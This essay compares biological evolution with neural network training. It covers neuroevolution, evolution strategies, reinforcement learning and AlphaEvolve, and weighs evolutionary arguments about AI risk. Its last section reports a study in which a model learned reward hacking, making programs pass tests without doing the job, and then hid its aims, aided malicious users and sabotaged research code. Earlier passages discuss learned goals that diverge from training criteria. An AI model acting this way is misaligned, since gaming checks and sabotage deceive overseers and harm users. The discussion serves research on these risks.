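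Gradient descent passes the test of informed variation, since each change is a correction calculated from the last result. Retention applies only loosely, because the network keeps its earlier improvements but does not copy itself. Reweighting does not apply, because there are no rival variants. Gradient descent also involves less foresight than the engineer's work, because the slopes it follows describe only what happens when each parameter changes a little. If two changes each raise the loss and only a large change in both lowers it, gradient descent will move away from the improvement, just as a fitness valley can stop a population from reaching a fitter state.

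### Small mutations follow the same path

Blind mutation and selection can reach the same result without calculating any slopes. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved this for a very simple kind of evolution. It starts with one network and adds to each parameter a small random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the loss has not risen, the mutant replaces its parent. Otherwise the parent stays and mutates again.

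About half of all small mutations raise the loss, and the procedure rejects them. The ones it accepts all move downhill along the slope, but in every other direction they are as likely to go one way as the other, so those movements cancel out on average. The average change in a parameter per attempt is therefore

−(σ ÷ √(2π)) × its slope ÷ overall steepness,

where the overall steepness is the square root of the sum of all the squared slopes. For slopes of 3 and 4 it is 5, so the parameters change by −0.24σ and −0.32σ on average. These changes are in the ratio 3 to 4, just as they are under gradient descent.

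Whitelam and colleagues also studied a version that sometimes accepts mutations that raise the loss, with a probability of e^(−β × rise in loss). If β is 1,000, a mutation that raises the loss by 0.001 is accepted 37 per cent of the time. Under this rule, the average change is −½βσ² times the slope, which is ordinary gradient descent with a step size of ½βσ².

The proof requires mutations so small that the slopes hardly change from parent to mutant, and a loss that depends only on the parameters. It describes the average over many independent runs. In one test, a network with 90 parameters learned a sine wave, and the average of 1,000 runs followed gradient descent closely. In another, averaging 100 runs of a network with 7,489 parameters gave almost the same network as gradient descent. But when β was 1,000, single runs looked little like gradient descent. Whitelam and colleagues also say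 that more complicated schemes, in which networks in a population communicate or mutations change a network's structure, do not correspond to simple gradient descent.

The mutations in this process are blind, and the direction comes entirely from which ones survive. The process can therefore reach the same network without informed variation, but it needs many more trials. If a mutation and a gradient step are equally long, the gradient step lowers the loss about 2.5 × √*N* times as much as the average attempted mutation, where *N* is the number of parameters. That is about 217 times for the network with 7,489 parameters and about 79,000 times for one with a billion. In large networks, most of a random mutation is movement at right angles to the gradient, which does little harm if those directions hardly affect performance but much more if they do.

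### Guess and check

A cruder procedure draws every parameter at random and checks whether the network labels all the training examples correctly. If the network makes any mistake, the procedure discards it and draws a new one from scratch, so even a partly successful network has no effect on later draws. The search ends when a network labels every example correctly.

In 2023, Chiang, Ni and colleagues reported in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* that networks found in this way did about as well on new examples as networks trained by gradient descent. This was surprising because many researchers thought gradient descent made large networks generalise. A network with far more parameters than training examples can fit those examples in countless ways, most of which fail on new examples. These researchers thought gradient descent was implicitly biased towards the ones that work. Chiang and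 colleagues concluded that generalisation does not depend strongly on the training method.

The experiments used very few examples because each extra one makes a random network less likely to label them all correctly. A rule that labelled pictures by tossing a coin would get 16 out of 16 right once in 65,536 tries on average, and each extra picture would halve its chances. Random networks do not behave exactly like coins, but the number of tries needed still grows exponentially with the number of pictures.

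Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a fault in the 2023 comparison of gradient descent with random drawing. They used 16 handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 7, and collected 2,000 networks trained by gradient descent and 2,000 drawn at random, all of which labelled the 16 digits correctly. When every weight started between −1 and 1, as in the 2023 experiments, gradient descent averaged 83.6 per cent on new digits and random drawing 82.8 per cent. But large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already tiny once the labels are right, and gradient descent almost stops. With the smaller starting weights normally used in practice, gradient descent reached 96.3 per cent. Random drawing did not improve, because shrinking all the weights in a layer does not change which label these networks choose.

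Guessing each digit's label would score about 50 per cent, so random networks that fitted the examples had roughly 70 per cent of the advantage over guessing that well-trained networks had. This gives both sides of the dispute some support, because much of the generalisation needed no improvement from one attempt to the next, but gradient descent added to it.

#### A preference for simple rules

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, investigated why a random network should generalise at all. Their networks learned rules with seven yes-or-no inputs, which allow 128 combinations. The networks were trained on 64 of these and had to predict the answers for the rest. There are 2⁶⁴ (about 2 × 10¹⁹) ways to fill in those 64 answers, and a learner that picked one at random did no better than chance on the unseen half.

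Networks with random weights compute simple rules far more often than complex ones, because the probability of computing a particular rule falls exponentially as the rule gets more complex. Mingard and colleagues weakened this bias in one type of network by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. When they trained the networks by gradient descent, those with the weaker bias did much worse on simple rules. All the networks did badly on very complex rules.

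The preference has to be very strong to work. In the less biased networks, the simplest rules were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as an average rule, but this was not enough, because the number of possible rules roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. A weaker preference therefore leaves the complex rules more probable in total. *Neural Redshift* (2024) likewise attributes the result of Chiang and colleagues to how a network's parameters determine its behaviour. It reports that the result persisted when the loss formula was changed but disappeared when the usual kind of network was replaced by one designed to have no such preference.

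This resembles the imaginary worm's bias towards repeated patterns, which arose because unused bits in its genome could take any value. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that large networks benefit from a similar kind of freedom. If a small network can explain the data, a large network can imitate it in an enormous number of ways, because many of its extra weights can vary without affecting the result. Most of the large networks that fit the data are then good ones. For a small network *w* units wide and *d* layers deep, and a large one *W* wide and *D* deep, the error of a randomly chosen large network that fits *n* examples is at most roughly

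*w* × *d* × *W* × *D* ÷ *n*,

leaving out constants and logarithms. If the small network is 10 wide and 3 deep and the large one is 1,000 wide and 10 deep, the top line is 300,000, although the large network has about nine million parameters. Madhow and Wang also show that the random network can still generalise when some of the training labels are wrong. They don't propose the procedure as a practical method, because nobody could draw enough networks.

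Researchers still disagree about how far these results extend. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, in which a network made of tables of numbers multiplied together fills in missing entries of a larger table. In this setting, guess and check provably gets worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper. By contrast, Peleg and Hein found that extra width in their digit networks left random networks mostly unaffected and improved trained ones, while extra depth harmed both.

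Guess and check is also close to what Popper's followers say evolution does. Each guess is made without the data, which are used only to eliminate the guesses that fail. The survivors still predict new cases, which answers the claim that pure elimination could not carry past results over to the future. They predict well because random guesses favour simple rules and the targets are simple enough for this to help. That preference was not learned from the data, since it existed before the first example, although researchers may have chosen this type of network because it had worked on earlier problems.

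### Evolution strategies

Guess and check gets nothing from its failures. A method called evolution strategies learns from good and bad candidates alike. It makes many slightly mutated copies of a network, scores each one, and moves the original by

change in parameters = step × average of [(score − mean score) × mutation].

The table shows four mutants of a network with two parameters, *a* and *b*. The score rises by 3 for each unit of *a* and by 1 for each unit of *b*, but the method has access only to the scores.

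| Change to *a* | Change to *b* | Score | Score minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 14 | +4 |
| +1 | −1 | 12 | +2 |
| −1 | +1 | 8 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | 6 | −4 |

For *a*, the average in brackets is (4 + 2 + 2 + 4) ÷ 4 = 3. For *b*, it is (4 − 2 − 2 + 4) ÷ 4 = 1. These match the two slopes, so a step of 0.1 raises *a* by 0.3 and *b* by 0.1. Keeping only the winner would have changed both parameters by the same amount, although *a* matters three times as much. The worst mutant contributed as much as the best one, because its poor result is evidence for moving in the opposite direction. Real mutations are random and less evenly balanced, so the method needs many of them to get a good estimate.

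The calculation also matches what reweighting does to a population's average. If the four mutants left offspring in proportion to their scores, their shares would change from 0.25 each to 0.35, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.15. The average of *a* would rise by 0.3 and the average of *b* by 0.1. Evolution strategies therefore passes the test of reweighting. Unlike a natural population, which would keep all four types, it then discards the mutants and starts the next round with copies of the average.

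In the basic method, success changes the point from which mutations start but not the pattern of the mutations. Some versions also adjust the pattern. Whitelam and colleagues mention covariance matrix adaptation, which mutates some parameters more than others and changes the size of the mutations as the search goes on. Such a version also passes the test of informed variation.

#### Fine-tuning large language models

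A large language model is a neural network that first learns to predict the next piece of a text, using gradient descent on a huge amount of writing. Developers then fine-tune this pretrained model for particular tasks. Most researchers thought evolution strategies could not work on networks this large, because random mutations point in so many directions. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that they had used the method successfully on all the parameters of multi-billion-parameter models for the first time. They presented it as an alternative to reinforcement learning, the standard approach to fine-tuning.

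Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, then showed that even a single round of mutation and selection can work. They made up to 5,000 randomly mutated copies of a pretrained model, scored each on a set of training questions, kept the best 50 and let them vote on each answer. With the same amount of training computation, this did about as well on most tasks as evolution strategies and two widely used reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. Using 200 processors at once, they trained a seven-billion-parameter model to 70 per cent accuracy on Countdown, a number puzzle, in 3.2 minutes.

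Voting accounts for some of this success. Keeping only the best copy, without a vote, worked much less well. In one comparison, the other methods also improved, to about 79 per cent on Countdown, when they could vote among several answers. Some of the gains were superficial. On a set of school maths problems, 19.0 percentage points of the gain came from putting an answer the model already had into the required format, and 12.3 came from solving problems the original model had got wrong.

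The method failed completely on networks that had not been pretrained, and it barely helped very small ones. As pretrained models got larger, a growing proportion of random changes improved them. Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in small networks that learned to continue curves. In an untrained network, random changes had almost no effect on the curve. In a network that had trained on several kinds of curve, the changes produced a range of plausible continuations. A network that had trained only on straight lines already continued lines almost perfectly, so the changes could not improve it.

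Pretraining therefore does for these networks roughly what the evolved link did for the bird's beak. The mutations are still blind, but the network turns many of them into coherent changes in behaviour of the kinds it met in training. Gan and Isola compare this to the Baldwin effect, the idea that evolution leads to starting points from which an animal can quickly learn what it needs. The variation in behaviour is informed, but by gradient descent during pretraining, so the success of random mutation afterwards does not show that selection alone could have trained the network.

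It also helps explain why a billion parameters are less of an obstacle than the earlier calculation suggested. Gan and Isola cite findings that large models need to change in only a few directions to learn a new task. In one case, researchers taught a model mathematical reasoning by changing only 13 parameters. If most changes in other directions do no harm, mutations can be much larger, so each attempt makes more progress.

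### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning mutates what a model produces and leaves its parameters alone until it has a result. The model writes several answers to a question, such as a maths problem, choosing each piece of text at random according to its own probabilities. A program then gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the basic version, called policy gradient, the update after each answer is

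change in parameters = step × reward × slope of the log-probability of that answer.

A right answer changes the parameters in the direction that makes that answer more probable, while a wrong answer has a reward of 0 and changes nothing.

Suppose a model can give three answers, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and only A is right. The model has an internal score for each answer, and a higher score means a higher probability. If it happens to give A and the step is 0.5, the score of A rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4, and the others fall by 0.15 and 0.25. The probability of A becomes 0.315. If it gives B or C, all three probabilities stay the same. Over many tries, the average change in an answer's score is

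step × present probability × (reward − average reward),

which has the same form as the rule for the cat that learned to press a lever.

The present probability appears in this formula because a model can only learn from successes that occur. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a batch of 16 tries has a 1.6 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁶) of containing a success. The other 98.4 per cent of batches change nothing. GRPO, which compares each reward with the batch average, does not help with these batches, because every reward is 0 and so equals the average. The first success takes about 63 batches on average, or about 62,500 if the model solves the problem once in a million tries.

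Unlike in a population that only reweights its types, a success on one problem can change what the model tries on others, because all its answers come from the same parameters. Suppose a hard problem needs ten correct steps in a row, and the model gets each one right half of the time. It then solves the problem once in 1,024 tries on average. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 80 per cent, the model solves the hard problem 10.7 per cent of the time, and a batch of 16 tries contains a success 84 per cent of the time. The easier problems serve the same purpose as the partial rewards in the 100-bit search. Past success has informed the variation, even though the reward for the hard problem is still all or nothing.

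#### Whether it adds anything new

Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about how often this happens in practice. They study it with a measure called pass@*k*, the proportion of problems a model solves at least once in *k* tries. The choice of *k* matters, as an invented example with two problems shows.

| | Success rate on problem 1 | Success rate on problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
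|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The trained model does much better with one try, but the original model does better with 256, because it almost always solves both problems at least once, whereas the trained model never solves the second.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, reports that, across several families and sizes of model, the trained models' lines of reasoning were already present in the base models, the versions from before reinforcement learning. Training made successful reasoning more frequent, but the trained models could no longer solve some problems that the base models sometimes solved. One would expect this if training reweighted existing lines of reasoning without adding new ones, just as a population without new mutations loses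 rare types while successful ones spread.

A project called ProRL reported the opposite later in 2025. Its researchers trained a small model for much longer than usual on a wide range of tasks, and it then solved some problems that the base model had failed in every attempt. Longer training would matter if gains on easier steps have to accumulate before the model can solve harder problems, as in the ten-step example.

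*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that the usual methods often only shift probability between answers the base model could already give. To get round this, the researchers sample many answers to find problems at the edge of the model's ability or beyond it. A teacher then gives guidance on those problems, and reinforcement learning strengthens the new kinds of reasoning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose in base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. This is good evidence that training can extend what a model does in 256 tries, but because the teacher supplied the new variants, it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would have found them by itself.

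The measure is imperfect. If the answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model that guesses at random will get it right at least once in 256 tries about 23 per cent of the time. And a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 tries will fail all 256 tries more than 97 per cent of the time, so an ability that looks new after training may have been present but rare before. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so "new" can hardly mean that an answer was impossible before. The important question is whether the answer was common enough to come up during training, just as strain D could spread from one cell in a million but not if there were no such cells.

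Improvement after training also does not always show that a model learned from its successes. Gan and Isola found tasks on which most random changes to a model improved its score. They suggest this may partly explain why other researchers have sometimes improved models by rewarding answers at random. To show that the successes mattered, an experiment would have to compare training on real rewards with training on random ones.

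### Search with language models as the source of mutations

Language models can also produce the variants for an evolutionary search while their own parameters stay fixed. The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025 to evolve computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe how it works.

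1. People write instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates.
2. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and shows them to a language model.
3. The language model writes modified versions.
4. The evaluator runs and scores them, and the system adds the best correct ones to its collection.
5. The system returns to the second step.

Keeping only the best program could leave the search stuck at a local maximum. AlphaEvolve may therefore divide its collection into "islands" that evolve mostly apart, or use MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each kind. For example, the best short program can survive even if a longer one scores higher, and a later change could make it the better of the two. A language model can also rewrite several lines at once, so it can sometimes reach a better program when changing one line at a time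 would lower the score first.

DeepMind tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them one at a time. In one test, the language model always received the original program instead of the better ones found since. In others, it received less background information, or the system used only a smaller language model. All these versions did worse than the full system on the two mathematical problems tested. The first result shows that retention still helped even with an informed source of variation, since the language model did better when it could build on what had already worked.

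Other groups soon built open versions of AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another, which evolves programs in separate populations, called islands, and can run on language models that anyone may download. It equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, though this comparison was not controlled. In direct comparisons with the same computing budget, it did better than OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine. The approach therefore does not depend on one company's models.

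#### What remains of blind variation

A language model given earlier attempts is far from blind in Simonton's sense, because it has some information about what will be useful. Its training on human-written code provides information about which changes tend to make sense, and the earlier programs show what has worked on this problem. But this information is not enough to predict reliably which proposals will succeed, so the system still needs an evaluator.

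One can estimate how much is left to trial and error. Suppose there are 100,000 possible one-line changes to a program, and only one of them helps. A search that picked changes at random would need 100,000 tries on average. If the language model proposes the right one once in every 50 tries, it needs only 50. Finding one change among 100,000 takes log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits of information. The language model's knowledge supplies log₂ 2,000, or 11 bits, and the evaluator supplies the remaining 5.6. The variation is therefore still partly blind, and how blind depends on the problem. On an easy problem the model may propose the answer at once, while on a problem unlike anything in its training data, its knowledge might contribute almost nothing or even make the search worse than random.

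Donald Campbell would have said that the 11 bits came from earlier rounds of blind trial. Some of them may have, if the programmers whose code the model was trained on had found their methods by trial and error. But the model learned from that code through gradient descent, whose steps were not blind, so Campbell's account does not describe how the model acquired the knowledge.

AlphaEvolve passes the tests of retention and informed variation, and it does some reweighting, since better programs are more likely to serve as parents. Whether its results generalise depends on the task. If it searches for one mathematical object, such as an arrangement of points that beats the record, there are no further cases to try, but code for working with encrypted data has to run correctly on data the evaluator never used. The language model does not improve during a search. It can use a successful program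 only when the system includes that program in the prompt, so if the next search starts from an empty collection, the model cannot draw on what the earlier search found.

The people running a search also learn from its results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how specialists who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out what to ask for. They often discovered hidden constraints in a problem only after seeing what the system produced, and then changed the goals and scores that guided the search. Natural selection has no counterpart to this kind of learning, because no one adjusts the criterion after a disappointing generation.

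## What evolution can tell us about trained AI systems

People who train an AI system can adjust the training criterion after a disappointing result, but they cannot directly choose what the system will end up pursuing. Some writers have used the history of life to predict what AI systems will pursue and how suddenly they might gain new abilities. These arguments rely on different features of evolution, so a difference between evolution and training may invalidate one without affecting another.

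| Observation about evolution | Prediction about AI | What AI development must share with evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Selection favoured reproduction, yet many people use contraception | A system trained on one criterion may pursue something else | Retention alone: the process keeps whatever gets good results, whatever the motive |
| Human abilities grew far faster than selection could add them | AI abilities may jump during training | A slow rate of learning, compared with the learning that goes on inside the system |
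| Competition produced animals that protect themselves and gather resources | Competition between AI systems will do the same | Blindness: nobody designs the variants or steers which of them spread |

### Contraception

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagined creatures that cared only about spreading their genes. They would have sex only to reproduce, and they would give up sweets as soon as sweets began to reduce their chances of having offspring. Humans are plainly not like this. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, used the same contrast to illustrate a general argument about machine learning:

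1. Evolution selected organisms for how well they spread their genes.
2. It produced human brains, which search for ways to reach goals of their own.
3. Spreading genes is not usually among those goals, so in new conditions people sometimes act against it, for example by deciding not to have children.
4. Training also selects a network by its results, and it might produce a network that searches for ways to reach a goal.
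5. That goal may therefore differ from the criterion used in training.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training process the base optimizer and a trained network that itself runs a search a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". Suppose that developers train an agent to reach the door of a maze, and that every door in training is red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things get the same score in every training maze. They would go to different places in a maze with a blue door and a red chair. Training could have produced either agent, because it ranks them only by where they go.

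This argument depends only on retention. It applies whether the agent's variations were blind or calculated by gradient descent, because both processes favour whatever scores well. Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison with evolution "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but do not expect it to stand up to intense scrutiny. An existence proof shows that such a mismatch can happen, but not how often it will.

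Evolution suggests why mismatches between a selection criterion and the resulting desires might be common. A child who cared only about her genes would have to work out that stubbing her toe slightly lowers her chance of reproducing in twenty years' time, whereas a child who dislikes pain can avoid it without that calculation. Natural selection has given people desires for things that usually led to offspring, and the more complicated the surroundings, the more calculation these desires save. But a desire serves the criterion only while the link between them holds, and contraception broke the link between sex and offspring.

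This reason may apply less to language models. Early humans had very little information from which to infer what would spread their genes. A pretrained language model has processed a vast amount of writing about what people want, so it may need fewer shortcuts to work out what its developers want. That would make it easier for the model to act on their wishes, but would not make it share them.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the contraception argument at the centre of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In an online supplement, *A lot of people want kids*, they answer the objection that plenty of people do want children by pointing out that hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible. Sperm and egg banks have to pay donors, while people compete fiercely for promotions. They also imagine a safe treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other machinery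 and prevents every illness. They expect most parents would be delighted for their children to have it, which would show that parents care about children and not about DNA.

A comment on *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* points out that whether these families have failed by evolution's standard in such a future depends on how one describes what selection favoured. They have failed if it favoured copying genes made of DNA, but may have succeeded if it favoured copying genes made of anything. Both descriptions fit everything that has happened so far, just as "door" and "red thing" both fit the training mazes, so it is unclear whether the parents would have departed from what selection favoured. This ambiguity should not reassure developers, because they care which of two descriptions their system ends up following.

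*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* distinguishes two claims. The first is that people trade reproduction against other things. The second, which is much stronger, is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI valued goodness only in the way that humans value genetic fitness. Contraception is good evidence for the first claim but weak evidence for the second, because humans now number more than eight billion and so have done very well by evolution's criterion so far. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the gap between what people pursue and genetic fitness opened only recently and will widen as technology gives people more ways to get what they like. They may be right, but this is a forecast about humans, not an observation, so it cannot be used as evidence for a forecast about AI.

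### Whether training is more like evolution or a lifetime

Quintin Pope, a critic of these comparisons, argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that contraception does not show a trained system going wrong in new conditions. Because brains keep learning throughout life, he says, ancient and modern humans are like two systems trained separately on different data, so their different behaviour is unsurprising. The worry about AI concerns a single system that behaves well in training and badly afterwards.

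His reply fits people who grew up with contraception better than people who first encountered it as adults. When the contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, a thirty-year-old woman had to learn what it did, but she could start taking it with the brain and desires she already had.

Her case can also be read in a way that favours the critics. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes argues that learning within a lifetime is a better model for AI training. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists his piece among critiques of Yudkowsky and Soares in *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* On this comparison, the genome corresponds to the program that developers write, including the learning rule and the reward, and growing up corresponds to training. The woman's brain had rewarded her for things like food, sex and company, never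 for copying genes, and she went on seeking what it rewarded. Her use of contraception then shows a gap between what evolution favoured and what the brain rewards. Developers who write the reward themselves can avoid that particular gap.

A second gap remains, because people do not simply pursue whatever their brains reward. Many refuse to try heroin although they know how rewarding it would be. *Natural selection vs gradient descent* includes one contributor's observation that a model that learns from some reward will not necessarily have the goal of maximising it, or even know what it is. The comparison with a lifetime therefore supports the main conclusion of the contraception argument without appealing to evolution.

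Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, use the same comparison to reach a more hopeful conclusion. Selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an organism learns during its life, so its control over behaviour is coarse, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network that produces the behaviour. The paper compares this training to upbringing. A person raised where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably think so too. Barnett et al. expect AI, like people, to become largely what its experience trains it to be.

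Yudkowsky and Soares start from the same difference and draw nearly the opposite conclusion in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, from which a whole brain has to develop. They argue that genes for real friendliness are a compact way to make someone seem like a good friend, so selection under this limit sometimes produced real friendliness. A neural network has room to store huge numbers of separate patterns of friendly conversation without being friendly. The language model Llama 3.1, one of their examples, has 405 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up about 1,000 times as much space as the genome.

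The size of the channel isn't decisive evidence for either side. Fine control over the parameters helps a network fit its training examples closely, which supports Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu where new situations resemble those examples. But when several rules fit all the examples, this control doesn't determine which one the network follows. Networks also tend to learn simple rules even when they have many more parameters than they need, so the extra room doesn't force them to store thousands of separate patterns. Hubinger and colleagues had drawn a different lesson from the narrow genome, suggesting that pressure to compress the brain's design may have favoured brains that search for ways to reach goals, because such a search can replace a long list of habits. Networks face no such pressure from a genome, so they may be less likely to develop goals of this kind.

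Others deny that training resembles learning within a lifetime more than it resembles evolution. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman points out that a network is trained before it is used, whereas people learn as they act, and that broad training takes an internet's worth of text. These differences are real, but the contraception argument doesn't depend on either. A commenter on *Natural selection vs gradient descent* makes the more relevant point that future systems may themselves do a great deal of learning. Gradient descent would then relate to that learning roughly as evolution relates to the learning of a brain.

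*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training AI systems to breeding animals. A breeder who wants gentle dogs can notice that one line has started to bite and stop breeding from it, which is closer to what developers do than anything that happens in the wild. But breeders also work by keeping the animals that have the traits they want, and they get unintended traits as well. Those who wanted bulldogs with flat faces produced dogs that struggle to breathe.

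### A sudden jump in ability

Human civilisation arose in a tiny fraction of the time that evolution took to produce the human brain. People who expect a sudden jump in AI abilities see evolution as a slow process that built a much faster learner, whose abilities soon exceeded anything evolution could have added. Gradient descent may likewise build a network that learns or plans in its own way. If so, the network's abilities may rise sharply during training, perhaps too fast for its developers' safeguards to keep up.

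Pope replies that the human jump had a special cause. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of this is lost when it dies, and only a small change in the population's genes carries over. Culture let humans pass some of their learning on. He illustrates the effect with rough figures:

- If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years.
- If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches the next generation, that still amounts to about 120,000 updates.
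- Natural selection makes one update in the same time.

On these figures, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change. In Pope's view, brains had improved smoothly all along, and the jump came when their learning stopped being wasted. AI training has no similar waste. Developers put most of their computing into one large training run, rather than running billions of steps of learning, deleting the result and then making one small adjustment to the starting point. Researchers have tried training methods with an inner and an outer process, and Pope describes one that used 10 to 40 times as much computing on the inner process as on the outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process.

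His arithmetic assumes that an update in one brain does as much as a generation of selection. A large sexual population can make dozens of useful genetic changes in a generation, which would cut the ratio to a few thousand, but culture would still be far faster. Culture in other animals is a bigger problem for his argument. Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching their elders, yet they have built no civilisation. Something about human brains, such as the capacity for language, must have allowed learning to build up over generations. A fairly small improvement in the learner may therefore have had an enormous effect, which is close to what the original argument claimed.

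In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, a character defending the comparison answers that evolution is the only known example of an outer process producing a general intelligence, and that its differences from gradient descent do not affect the lesson. But being the only example does not make evolution a good guide. If Pope is right about what caused the human jump, a defender has to show that the same cause, or another with a similar effect, is present in AI.

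Yudkowsky had offered such a cause long before. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, he noted that what a cat learns is lost when it dies, but his case for a jump in AI rests on AI redesigning itself. Genes have only rarely changed how natural selection works, as when sex evolved, and scientists have not redesigned the human brain. An AI that could improve its own means of improvement would not have this limit, so each gain could speed up the next. He admits that this is still reasoning by analogy.

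Pope accepts that AI systems could speed up AI research, or seek out training data that makes them more capable, and that either might lead to rapid progress. He expects this progress to be less abrupt than the rise of culture, and says researchers can study the risks in existing systems. The remaining dispute is over how much AI contributes to AI research and how quickly that contribution grows. People can measure both without reference to early humans.

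One kind of waste persists after training, because most models, like the language model in AlphaEvolve, lose what they work out in use unless someone saves it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the models of 2024 to people who remember the distant past but not what anyone told them yesterday. If developers found an efficient way to pool what millions of copies learn in use, they would remove a loss similar to the one Pope describes. The gain would depend on how much of that learning is new, since many copies probably rediscover the same things.

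### A slow process that checks a fast one

Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* argues that many systems have good reason to combine a slow outer process with a fast inner one. The outer process responds to results that matter in themselves, such as death or bankruptcy, while the inner process learns from richer signals that may be misleading. A firm that learned only from whether it went bankrupt would get one bit of information about millions of decisions. Firms therefore watch their sales and costs every week, and bankruptcy eventually removes those that watch the wrong things.

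In one of his examples, DeepMind trained a population of 30 agents to play capture-the-flag in a video game. Within each match, an agent learned by reinforcement from events that earned points. After a set of matches, a second process replaced agents that did badly with mutated copies of better ones. The mutations could change how much reward each event produced in the agent's own reward system.

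Suppose one agent's reward system gives a point for hitting an opponent and a point for capturing a flag. The agent learns to chase opponents and collects 12 points a match, but its team wins only 30 per cent of the time. Another agent gets a tenth of a point for a hit and a full point for a flag. It collects three points a match, but its team wins 60 per cent of the time. Learning cannot correct the first agent's mistake, because chasing opponents earns it a high reward. The outer process selects agents by their wins, so it replaces the first agent with a variant of the second. An agent could eventually learn from wins alone, but each match would provide at most one bit of information for judging everything it did.

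With contraception, human decision-making has diverged from what natural selection favours, and selection has not yet had time to respond. If one per cent of people had a heritable desire for large families and left ten per cent more children than others, people with that desire would make up half the population after about 48 generations, or some 1,200 years. Developers can check a model against real results in weeks and change its training, so a similar mismatch in AI need not last as long if they notice it.

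Eliminating failures is a limited check. Gwern points out that firms do not copy themselves accurately, so bankruptcy removes bad firms without building up better ones the way selection among organisms does. The check also works only if something survives the failure. When one firm fails, others stay in business, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI powerful enough to kill everyone has to be safe on the first attempt. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reply that AI systems will pass through many intermediate levels of power, at which people can observe problems and correct them. That helps only if behaviour at those levels predicts behaviour at higher ones, which again depends on what training has retained.

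### What training retains besides the rewarded act

In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a study of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, for example by making a program pass its tests without doing its job. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where those ways worked.

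The model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in situations where nobody had rewarded misconduct. It cooperated with malicious users, hid its aims and tried to sabotage research code. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the other misconduct was much less common.

Training therefore strengthens whatever mechanism in the network produced the rewarded act, and the same mechanism may produce other acts as well. In the same way, selection for a longer upper beak also lengthens the lower one when a developmental link joins the two. What comes with the rewarded act also depends on how that act is framed. Both versions of the experiment rewarded cheating, but they framed it differently and left the model with different habits elsewhere.

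Anthropic's *Persona selection model* (2026) suggests an explanation. On this account, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves.

A made-up calculation shows how framing could then matter. Suppose that honest characters have 95 per cent of the probability at first and would cheat on one task in 100. Dishonest characters have the other 5 per cent and would cheat on half of all tasks. If training works like Bayes' rule and rewards one act of cheating, the probability of a dishonest character rises to

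(0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 72 per cent.

If the instructions permit cheating, honest characters might also cheat on half of the tasks. Cheating then isn't evidence about honesty, so the probability stays at 5 per cent. The model learns to cheat whether or not the instructions permit it, but it becomes likely to act dishonestly elsewhere only if they don't.

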